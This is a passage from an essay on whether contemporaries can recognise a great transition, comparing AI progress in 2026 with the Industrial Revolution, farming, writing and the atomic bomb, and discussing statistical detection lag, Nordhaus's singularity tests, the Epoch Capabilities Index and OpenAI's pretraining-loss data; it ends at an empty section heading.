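People also get used to rapid change. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists some of the news from one week in November. Besides the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved the same conjecture in complexity theory, which had been open for 47 years, and released their results five hours apart. A Stanford physicist published a theory of quantum gravity developed with an AI model over several months, and a historian used the same model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook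 from 1808 in 22 minutes. Bauschard points out that any of these stories would have led the news a few years earlier, but that week they had to compete with one another.

Habituation affects how surprised people are more than it affects what they know. The stories were public, and Bauschard easily saw a pattern in them. But when astonishing results arrive steadily, someone who compares each month only with the one before will find nothing unusual.

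Secrecy can also prevent recognition by keeping evidence from people who would have understood it. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago in 1942. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons almost three years later, from headlines about Hiroshima.

AI companies are less secretive than that, but outsiders don't always believe them. Many people brought their forecasts forward in November 2026, after METR reported on the pace of research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz was exasperated, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing that pace for months. He asked whether people had really needed three METR researchers to confirm it. People had some reason to wait for confirmation, since a company that sells AI benefits when its progress sounds dramatic.

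A change may reach most people late. Pesce writes that AI affected programmers first and copywriters in 2025, and he expects lawyers and financial advisers to be among the next. A programmer and a nurse could therefore disagree about whether a transition was under way, even if both described their own work accurately.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Spread evenly, that is less than 0.07% a year, which nobody would notice in daily life. They treat such small effects as evidence against general intelligence, but slow adoption would explain them equally well, since even a superb AI doctor makes no difference to a hospital that doesn't use it yet.

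### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky argues that people would hesitate to act on the signs of AGI even if they noticed them. He cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but only 10% did when two actors in the room pretended not to care. Of eight groups of three ordinary students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had responded independently and at the same rate as those who were alone, someone would have responded in about 98% of groups.

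Yudkowsky attributes this to embarrassment. Nobody wants to be seen panicking over nothing, so each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and the others look calm too. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false.

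Yudkowsky predicts that no comparable signal will come before AGI itself, because people can explain away any lesser achievement, as they did with chess. He doesn't expect experts to supply one either. Leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when AI seemed really clever in conversation. Yudkowsky thinks these signs would come too late. Work at the frontier always feels difficult, because top researchers are paid to work on problems that a student couldn't finish in a week.

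Even the people who make a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Everyone else knew less than they did, and Yudkowsky points out that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, not what the average researcher knows.

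Eliezer Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One said emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said scoring 80% or more on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, a new system had reached about 70%, up from a previous best of 50 to 60%. The prediction hadn't failed yet, but people who found it so hard to predict two years ahead had little reason to be confident about decades.

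Events since 2017 mostly support Yudkowsky. He imagined future sceptics pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and people still disagree about what this means. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists other achievements that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at Go, creating art and driving cars, none of which persuaded everyone.

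The embarrassment has also lasted. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that in November expected AI to match the researchers at a leading laboratory in 2027. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at perhaps 20% that AI would make normal life impossible within a year. When Wennerberg mentioned people with such fears at a book talk by a critic of the technology industry, the audience laughed.

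One laugh is weak evidence about public opinion. But Wennerberg also complains that researchers mention possible extinction as if it were a fun fact, or bury it under dry qualifications. Listeners who judge danger by how worried others look would find either reassuring.

### Acting without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021) replies to Yudkowsky that people rarely need a fire alarm. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in a group stayed where they were even though an alarm was ringing. She suspects that alarms help mostly because they wake people up and because someone in authority has decided in advance that everybody must leave.

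Grace adds that people have responded to other dangers without a single decisive signal. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and investigated. The US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Concern about genetic engineering also began with a few biologists and led to an international conference. She accepts that fear of embarrassment slows people down, but not that it paralyses them.

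A reader's comment beneath Yudkowsky's essay suggests that Wright and Fermi may have reasoned quite well and been unlucky in their forecasts. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1 expects to need 20 more rolls at the start, and still expects 20 more just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, if a breakthrough is equally likely every year, a well-informed expert will expect the same wait the year before it happens as decades earlier. This weakens the charge of expert bias, but it makes the lack of warning worse, because even an unbiased expert couldn't provide any.

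Whether Grace or Yudkowsky is right depends largely on how fast the transition happens. Gradual persuasion worked for the ozone layer because the damage took decades. It might also work if the transition were spread over many firms and many years. But if AI improved itself inside one company within months, most people would still be checking whether anyone else saw a danger.

Grace's most useful observation is that people build fire alarms. A government could build one for AI by deciding now to order an inspection or a pause if AI reaches some measurable level. Ministers would find it less embarrassing to act on that decision than to react to a surprise, because they would only be following a rule made when nobody was frightened. Agreeing on the level would be difficult, but easier before anyone is close to reaching it.

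### Announcing a transition that isn't happening

People also announce great changes that never come. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, recalls a sermon that Wulfstan, Archbishop of York, gave in 1014, after Viking armies had driven the English king into exile. Wulfstan told his listeners that "this world is in haste, and it is nearing the end." He had excellent evidence of a crisis, but no evidence that the world was about to end.

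People have raised false alarms about AI too. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, published three years after the chatbot's release, Gary Marcus recalls that some people expected language models to lead to AGI by 2025. Some even feared that the next major model, GPT-5, would kill everyone.

A warning can be right even if the event comes later than expected. In *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, Mowshowitz imagines someone who hears in 1906 that the risk of a war between the great powers is growing, and announces in 1911 that the danger has passed because there has been no war. The warning was right, because the war began in 1914. But someone who never gives a deadline can always use this defence, so warnings deserve more credit when they include a date or a sign that would show them to be wrong.

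Changes of mood are a poor guide to whether an announcement is true. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, forecasts of imminent AGI became popular in late 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length. Scepticism followed later in 2025, and by early 2026 many experts were predicting an intelligence explosion. Throughout, AI kept getting a little more useful every month.

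Careful people can also draw opposite conclusions from the same sign. Suppose an impressive result appears in 90% of decades in which a transition is under way and 10% of decades in which it isn't. After seeing the result, someone who had put the chance of a transition at 1% should raise it to about 8%, while someone who had put it at 20% should raise it to about 69%. Both have reasoned correctly, even though the first will seem complacent and the second hysterical.

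A false alarm wastes money and makes the next warning harder to believe, but a missed transition might leave no chance to respond. That is a reason to prepare before being certain, but not to plan around a single date. Mowshowitz thinks there is a real chance of superintelligence in 2027, and rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans that would fail if it arrived later.

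## What contemporaries saw of earlier transitions

We can partly test Kevin Kelly's claim that nobody can recognise a great transition from within against history. The best test is the British Industrial Revolution, which historians usually date from about 1760 to 1830. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, ranks it with the adoption of farming as one of the two greatest changes in society since hunting and gathering. Unlike the adoption of farming, it happened in a country full of newspapers, pamphlets and parliamentary debates, so we can check what people wrote at the time.

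### How fast Britain changed

Output per worker grew much more slowly during the Industrial Revolution than economists once thought. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that it grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts the figure at 0.31%, down from 0.43% a year between 1770 and 1800. Output per worker rose by about 16% in the fifty years to 1820, an increase that would take less than eight years at 2% annual growth.

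*British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) gives annual growth rates for output per head over a longer period. The top row covers England, and the other rows cover Great Britain.

| Period | Total output | Population | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650s to 1700 | 0.78% | −0.04% | 0.82% |
| 1700 to 1750s | 0.49% | 0.30% | 0.19% |
| 1750s to 1800s | 1.21% | 0.77% | 0.44% |
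| 1800s to 1850s | 2.08% | 1.34% | 0.74% |

Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, find that British output per head grew faster in the late seventeenth century than during the Industrial Revolution, and that its trend began to rise in the 1660s after centuries without growth. Even total output took about 34 years to double at the fastest rate in the table, whereas Hanson gives his industrial growth mode a doubling time of 15 years.

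The later growth was extraordinary because the population was rising so fast. In the late seventeenth century the population shrank slightly, which left more land for each person. After 1770 it grew more than twice as fast as the earlier economy could have supported without a fall in wages. Crafts calculates that the extra people would once have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, but wages rose by 12%. The most remarkable thing about the period was therefore that living standards didn't fall as they once would have, which is very hard to notice.

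New machinery also affected only part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed just 13% of workers. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points to annual productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769.

Nobody at the time had figures like these. Britain held its first census in 1801, and economists did not regularly calculate national income until the twentieth century. England's population rose by more than a third between 1688 and 1780, but the philosopher Richard Price argued in 1780 that it had fallen by about a quarter.

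### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected

The leading economists of the period expected growth to stop. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, Thomas Malthus his essay on population in 1798, and David Ricardo his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1817. Wrigley explains that they reasoned from the need for labour, capital and land in all production. Labour and capital could increase, but the supply of land was fixed.

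Land supplied raw materials and fuel as well as food. Making more woollen cloth required more pasture for sheep, and smelting more iron required more woodland for charcoal. A growing economy therefore had to farm poorer land or work its existing land harder. Either way, each extra worker and each extra pound of capital produced less than the one before, so wages and profits fell until growth stopped. Better techniques could only delay this. Wrigley (2003) recalls in a British Academy lecture that Malthus added that an unchecked population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8), while food supplies grow at best arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4).

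Britain escaped by burning coal, which stores the energy of plants that grew millions of years ago and takes up hardly any farmland. Wrigley points out in a VoxEU column that using charcoal to make as much iron as Britain produced in the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering the whole country with trees. By his figures, coal already supplied 61% of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1750s, two decades before *The Wealth of Nations*.

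The economists must have known about coal, since it heated London, but they did not see that it removed the limit on which their theory depended. This was easier to miss before steam engines became common, because coal could supply only heat, and muscles still did most of the work.

Their forecast was wrong but reasonable. Wrigley argues that they had accurately described earlier periods of industrial growth, according to *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education review of his essays. Every previous boom had ended, and they had a good explanation of why.

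### How much the economists missed

In 1976 the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that Adam Smith had not noticed the Industrial Revolution. Kennedy (2005), in *Significance of Smith's 'Unawareness'?*, accepts the claim and says it annoys people who regard *The Wealth of Nations* as a treatise on the economics of capitalism.

Smith's choice of examples supports Kindleberger. *Adam Smith's Watch-Making Example* (Conversable Economist, 2016) quotes the economic historians Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda, who point out that Smith ignored most of the famous inventions in textiles, iron and steam when he discussed technical progress. He wrote about watches instead, and claimed that their price might have fallen by as much as 95% in a century.

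Kelly and Ó Gráda tested Adam Smith's claim about falling watch prices using the values of more than 3,200 stolen watches recorded in London criminal trials between 1685 and 1810. Equitable Growth's *Adam Smith, Watch Prices, and the Industrial Revolution* reports that real prices fell by 1.3% a year, or about 73% over a century. Smith exaggerated the fall, but he had identified real and sustained technical progress in an industry that later historians mostly neglected.

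He also wrote too early to see much of the rest. Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machine was only seven years old in 1776, and Watt's engines were just coming into commercial use. Kennedy (2005), in *What Industrial Revolution?*, notes that Watt worked at Glasgow University from 1756 to 1765. Smith taught there for much of that time but left in 1764, a year before Watt thought of his great improvement to the steam engine.

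Historians seem to disagree more sharply about whether contemporaries in general noticed the Industrial Revolution. Wrigley calls it "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries", and thinks the man in the street in the 1790s would have been astonished to hear that he was living through one. Joel Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, calls the idea that contemporaries were unaware of it "simply and patently false". He points out that Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles* because he worried about its effect on employment. He also warns against relying on Malthus, who was mainly interested in population and farming, or on Jane Austen, who lived mostly in the south of England, far from the mills.

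Yet Mokyr supports his own view by citing another work by Wrigley, in which Wrigley says that the classical economists knew all about the new technology but, largely on theoretical grounds, did not believe that growth would last. The two historians therefore agree on most of the facts about what people noticed and what economists expected.

### Those who noticed

Some people in the 1780s saw a revolution coming. *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution* (Hardy, 2016) quotes the journalist William Combe, who wrote in 1789 that Arkwright's invention had "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain." A single water wheel could by then spin more than 4,000 threads at once. In 1812 the poet Robert Southey described a tremendous change over the previous forty years, which he blamed largely on machinery. He thought it had harmed the poor most. Two years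 later the statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that the progress of manufactures "exceeds all credibility."

Contemporaries could not be sure that Britain's boom would last, because it might have depended on the war with France, which continued for most of the period from 1793 to 1815. Peace brought a slump, and for several years it seemed that the boom had depended on the war. Then the economy recovered in the early 1820s without a war to support it, which was much better evidence of a lasting change.

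Politicians drew that conclusion quickly. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament that anyone returning after thirty years away "would find the whole face of the country entirely altered". In 1824 he supported a campaign for a statue of Watt in Westminster Abbey, an honour no inventor had received before. By then, about 55 years after Watt's and Arkwright's patents, people had good reason to believe that a transition was under way. Steam had not yet had most of its effect, and most British workers had never set foot in a cotton mill. Recognition was slow, but it still came earlier than Kelly claims is possible, since he says people can recognise a transition only by looking back from the new level.

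The observers also got important things wrong. Colquhoun and Liverpool praised the steam engine decades before it did much for the economy. They had picked the right technology but probably overestimated what it had already done. Hardy argues that their fascination with cotton and steam hid the older growth of crafts and commerce. Southey thought ordinary people's character had barely changed between the Reformation and about 1770, although by Broadberry's figures farming's share of the workforce had dropped from 58% in 1522 to 39% in 1700.

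Workers in the affected trades could see the change without statistics. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, which at first created more work for handloom weavers. According to Crafts, their number rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Power looms then replaced most of them, and only 43,000 were left by 1850. Their weekly pay fell from 276 pence in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830. Weavers could hardly have missed this, but they had no way of knowing from it that their grandchildren would be richer.

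### The history of the phrase

The phrase "industrial revolution" began in French. Its earliest known use is in a letter of July 1799 by the diplomat Louis-Guillaume Otto, who announced that France had joined the race to industrialise. *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, a page on a school history website, says that French writers in the 1820s contrasted Britain's industrial revolution with their own political one. The economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui used the phrase in 1837, and the Belgian writer Natalis de Briavoinne used it in 1839.

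Friedrich Engels took up the phrase "industrial revolution" in his book on the English working class, published in German in 1845. John Stuart Mill used it in English in 1848, but Engels's book was not translated into English until 1887. By then the historian Arnold Toynbee had made the phrase popular through his *Lectures on the Industrial Revolution*, published posthumously in 1884. Howe's *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* describes how historians and economists were soon arguing about whether protection or free trade had caused the Industrial Revolution.

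The name therefore took more than a century to become common in English, but people noticed the change much sooner. Southey described a revolution caused by machinery without using the name. As Mokyr remarks, hardly anyone in the Roman Empire would have said they were living in classical antiquity.

### Farming and writing

Farming began independently in several parts of the world, starting in south-west Asia about 11,500 years ago. The ears of wild wheat break apart when ripe and scatter their grain. Harvesting and replanting favoured plants that kept their grain, but these took between one and three thousand years to become the norm. If the change took 2,000 years, or about 80 human generations, their share of the crop grew on average by little more than one percentage point per generation, too slowly for any farmer to have seen it happening.

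Farming then spread across Europe at roughly a kilometre a year, though its arrival in a particular place could be abrupt. Farmers reached Britain around 4000 BC, and ancient DNA suggests that they and their descendants replaced most of the earlier population within a few centuries. A local hunter would have noticed strangers arriving with cattle, but he could not have known that their way of life was spreading over much of the world and would eventually support cities. The archaeologist Gordon Childe popularised the name "Neolithic Revolution" in 1936, more than 10,000 years after the transition began.

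Writing developed faster, but the people who invented it left no account of what they were doing. The earliest tablets from the Sumerian city of Uruk, from around 3300 BC, mostly record things like grain, animals and workers. Scribes began writing literature more than 500 years later.

In a Sumerian poem that survives in copies from about 1800 BC, King Enmerkar invents writing by pressing a message into clay because it is too long for his messenger to remember. The poem reduces centuries of gradual change to a single act, whereas Kelly expects people to understand a transition when they look back on it.

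### The atomic bomb

News of nuclear weapons spread around the world within days. An American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and President Harry Truman announced what it was sixteen hours later. Within a week, the US government had published a long technical account of how the bomb was developed. In January 1946, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission to deal with atomic energy. That year, the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to prevent wars rather than win them.

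People understood the atomic bomb so quickly partly because they already had the idea of one. H. G. Wells had written about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, and in 1939 physicists had openly discussed the energy released by splitting uranium. After a single bomb destroyed a city, very little doubt remained.

The atomic bomb was kept so secret that Truman knew almost nothing about it until he became president in April 1945. Recognising the change didn't make people good at predicting its consequences. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in 1949.

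### Why some changes were easier to see

| | Farming | Writing | Industrial Revolution | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Thousands of years | Centuries | About 70 years | Under seven years from the discovery of fission |
| Visible event | None known | None known | Mills and engines in some districts | Hiroshima |
| Records from the time | None | Accounts, but no description of the change | Plentiful, but few national statistics | Plentiful, but secret until August 1945 |
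| Ready concept | None known | None known | Political revolution, as a comparison | The atomic bomb of fiction and physics |
| Recognition | Thousands of years later | Unknown | From the 1780s, and widespread by the 1820s | Within days |

The speed of change within a lifetime seems to matter most to whether contemporaries noticed it. The cases differ in too many ways to prove this, but a comparison within Britain is fairer. Manchester and rural Hampshire had the same language, newspapers and ideas in 1810, but change was rapid in Manchester and slow in Hampshire. Most of the people who wrote about the change had seen or studied the cotton industry.

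A visible event can make almost everyone recognise a transition, as Hiroshima did. The Industrial Revolution had no comparable event, so awareness of it spread through export figures, travel and argument.

Existing concepts can help or hinder people in recognising a transition. Writers could compare what was happening in the mills to the French Revolution. The classical economists had a much more exact idea of growth, but it implied that any boom must end. An expert with a good theory of the past may therefore take longer to recognise a transition than a journalist who has just visited a factory.

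### Hindsight and the choice of cases

These cases are a biased sample. Historians remember them because they turned out to matter, and a transition that nobody ever recognised couldn't appear in the table. Combe and Colquhoun are also easy to quote because they were right. To judge how well people recognise transitions, we would also need to count the writers who announced revolutions that never came, and nobody has done so.

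The Industrial Revolution poses a subtler problem. Mokyr points out that it was a series of events which later historians found convenient to group under one name. Hardy shows that these historians took much of their picture of it, with its sudden start and its emphasis on cotton and steam, from people who had lived through it. It is hardly surprising that those people noticed what the historians included. If historians had defined the change by the growth of coal use or the movement of workers out of farming, it would have begun before 1700, and its early observers would look much less perceptive.

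The lack of contemporary evidence about farming and writing doesn't support Kelly either. People who couldn't write, or who used writing only for bookkeeping, could have noticed these changes without recording them. Language might have arrived unnoticed, as Kelly supposes, but its arrival left even less evidence.

The comparison with artificial intelligence is also limited. Weavers lost their trade and generals lost their old idea of war, but people still worked out for themselves what had happened. In a transition to artificial intelligence, people might increasingly rely on the machines' analysis to judge whether it was under way.

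## What measurements could show it under way

Economic growth varies from year to year, so an unusually good year might be the start of a transition or just luck. The detection lag is the time between a change in the trend and when data can distinguish it from noise. This lag limits how soon even an open-minded observer could recognise a transition from statistics.

### Detection lag

Suppose annual growth varies around a known trend with a standard deviation of σ, and the trend then rises by Δ. The average of n years of growth has a standard error, or typical error, of σ/√n. By a common test, the rise is clear once it equals two standard errors, so that Δ = 2σ/√n. The lag in years is therefore

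n = (2σ/Δ)²

The table uses a σ of 2 percentage points, roughly the variation in a large modern economy.

| Rise in annual growth (Δ) | Detection lag |
|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 256 years |
| 1 point | 16 years |
| 2 points | 4 years |
| 4 points | 1 year |
| 8 points | 3 months, so the first annual figure shows it |

British output per head grew about 0.25 percentage points a year faster in the second half of the eighteenth century than in the first. Even a modern statistical office could not have confirmed that change within a lifetime.

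The formula assumes that the trend rises suddenly and stays up, that random variation in one year doesn't carry over into the next, and that accurate figures are available immediately. Real booms and slumps last for several years, which makes the lag longer. A gradual rise also takes time to detect. If growth increased by 0.1 percentage points every year, it would pass the test after about 18 years, when it was already 1.8 points higher.

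Statisticians don't know the old trend exactly. If they did, they would need 16 years of later data to confirm a one-point rise, but if they had to estimate the trend from 20 earlier years, they would need 80. With only 16 earlier years, no amount of later data would be enough, because it wouldn't reduce their uncertainty about the old trend.

Even under ideal conditions, the chance of detecting a one-point rise after 16 years is only 50%, because random variation is as likely to lower the average as to raise it. After 36 years, the chance is about 84%. The best measures are therefore those that a transition would change by much more than they normally vary.

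### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. Growth that fast would be obvious without a statistical test, so he looked for signs that should appear earlier.

His central question is how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour and materials. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, firms respond to a cheaper input by using so much more of it that its share of their costs rises. If it is below 1, the share falls and the inputs that remain scarce limit growth, just as food and cooks would still limit a restaurant that had free computers.

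Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, capital that improves by 10% a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth rose beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing 200% a year, although nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

He began with consumers, using American data on 89 categories of spending since 1929. If people spent a growing share of their money on the things whose prices fell fastest, total consumption would grow faster. Those categories tended to lose share slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. Even if they had gained share, growth would only have risen towards that of the fastest-improving industry and would still have been limited.

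A true singularity would have to come from production, for which Nordhaus set six tests.

| Measure | Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between labour and capital | Elasticity above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Accelerating | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Rising by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, but far off |
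| Capital per unit of output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising, though not for computers themselves | Positive, but more than a century off |
| Productivity outside information technology | Accelerating, if official figures miss improvements in computing | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus tested productivity outside information technology in response to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were improving faster than the statistics recorded, the industries that use them would show unexplained productivity gains.

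He dated the singularity by extending the trends that gave positive results. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. At its recent pace, the share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. But in his model the share rises faster as capital improves, so assuming a constant pace gives too late a date. The recent rise may also have little to do with computers, since some economists attribute much of it to housing or measurement errors.

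Nordhaus (2021) published a later version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post summarising it, reports that the tests still implied no singularity before 2100. Both versions came out before ChatGPT, so they can't show what language models have done to the economy. Nordhaus intended the tests as a "running scoreboard", and anyone could repeat them with new data.

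### Gordon's objection

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, is more sceptical than Nordhaus. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that electricity, the car and clean running water transformed life more than computers have, and that the growth data show no trace of a singularity. Computers revived productivity growth from about 1994 to 2004, but the revival faded. Nordhaus plots Gordon's estimates next to his own, going back to 1890. Productivity growth rises until the mid-twentieth century and then falls, whereas an approaching singularity should make it rise.

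This is a strong objection to the view that an economic singularity was under way in 2016, but much weaker evidence that no transition has started since. Steam power added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, even though it had begun to change industry decades earlier. If AI raised growth by less than 0.07 percentage points a year, as the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated, the effect would take more than 3,000 years to pass the test for detection.

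Business records can show a change sooner than national accounts. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports figures from the payments company Stripe, whose founders think the singularity has begun. In 2026 new sign-ups rose 50% on the year before, the largest increase in Stripe's history, and the number of companies formed through its incorporation service more than doubled. The median new customer earned 50% more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage.

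These changes are large enough to stand out from ordinary variation, but Stripe's customers are not a random sample of the economy. The company may be attracting more businesses from its competitors, or more of the kind that grow quickly. Kahn also cites an analysis of US census data in which one-person firms increased by 20% from 2025 while the formation of larger ones stayed roughly flat. AI may be helping people work alone, but some of these owners may have started a business because they lost a job.

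### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on tests of AI models can change even sooner, because researchers can test a model before anyone adopts it. A single test, or benchmark, is useful only until models get nearly everything right, so a long record has to link old benchmarks to new ones. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The statistical method resembles one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a related index for mathematics gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

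P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Fitting the formula to many models and questions gives every model a score, even if some never took the same test. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

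Epoch AI found that the best score on its main index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The analysis included a model from November 2025, so it was done at least 19 months after the start of the acceleration it identified.

The April 2026 report examined the acceleration more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on the main index, on the mathematics index, and on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete half the time. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for older models and another, about two to three times as steep, for models trained to reason at length before answering.

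On WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning skill that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fit the results best. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. But the measures that show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. AI may have improved less in work that is harder to check.

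The shape of the acceleration matters more for a singularity than its size. One good invention could produce a steeper straight line, whereas a curve that keeps bending upwards would suggest feedback. Several accelerating curves predicted individual measures well, so the data could not show which was right. The scale could also create a bend, since ten points near the top may not represent the same gain in ability as ten near the bottom.

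METR used Anthropic's version of the index when it concluded that the company's rate of progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump at the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, with no lasting acceleration, could explain the results for public models alone. That explanation becomes untenable when unreleased models are included, and the rate is then about 1.9 times the earlier one.

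The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, accepts the acceleration but suggests a different cause. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, and Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later. If AI-assisted research had doubled the pace again, progress should now be about four times the original pace rather than twice.

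This explanation fits the public scores and does not require AI to be improving itself. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted the reasons, so outsiders can't weigh the two explanations properly. Another large speed-up at either company would count against nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can introduce reasoning models only once.

### Pretraining loss

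Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns to predict text, before its developers train it to solve problems and follow instructions. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. If it gave a probability p to the word or piece of a word that actually came next, its loss on that piece is −ln(p), and its overall loss is the average across all pieces. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the overall loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations.

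Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from this training in prediction, and that other methods mostly put that intelligence to use. He published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the figures, fits two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The published figures cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

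Outsiders learned of this break about nine months late because OpenAI did not publish the data until 22 November. The company could have seen it much sooner. For AI, secrecy may therefore delay detection more than statistical noise does.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the most convincing rival explanation. For two years OpenAI had failed to make its pretraining runs much larger. Greg Brockman, its president, described the model that ended this period as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied everything its researchers had learned and used computing power it had been unable to exploit, loss would fall suddenly even if AI had done none of the research. The fall would slow once this backlog was used up, whereas a self-improvement loop should keep loss falling quickly.

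Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the break is an artefact of the measurement. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI has changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can alter the loss per piece. A model trained on more code like OpenAI's would also score better without necessarily improving at anything else.

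Loss and benchmark scores give different dates for when AI progress accelerated. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although AI learned to do advanced mathematics in that time. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Loss is measured before that stage, so it could not have shown the acceleration of 2024.

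The Epoch index did not show the break of 2026. METR proposed on 5 December that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model that predicts text better may still gain less than another from writing out a long chain of reasoning. If METR is right, someone who watched only one measure would miss real changes.

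Loss is also hard to translate into anything people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A sharp fall in loss therefore shows that models are getting better at prediction, but not how close they are to running a laboratory.

### Programmers' output

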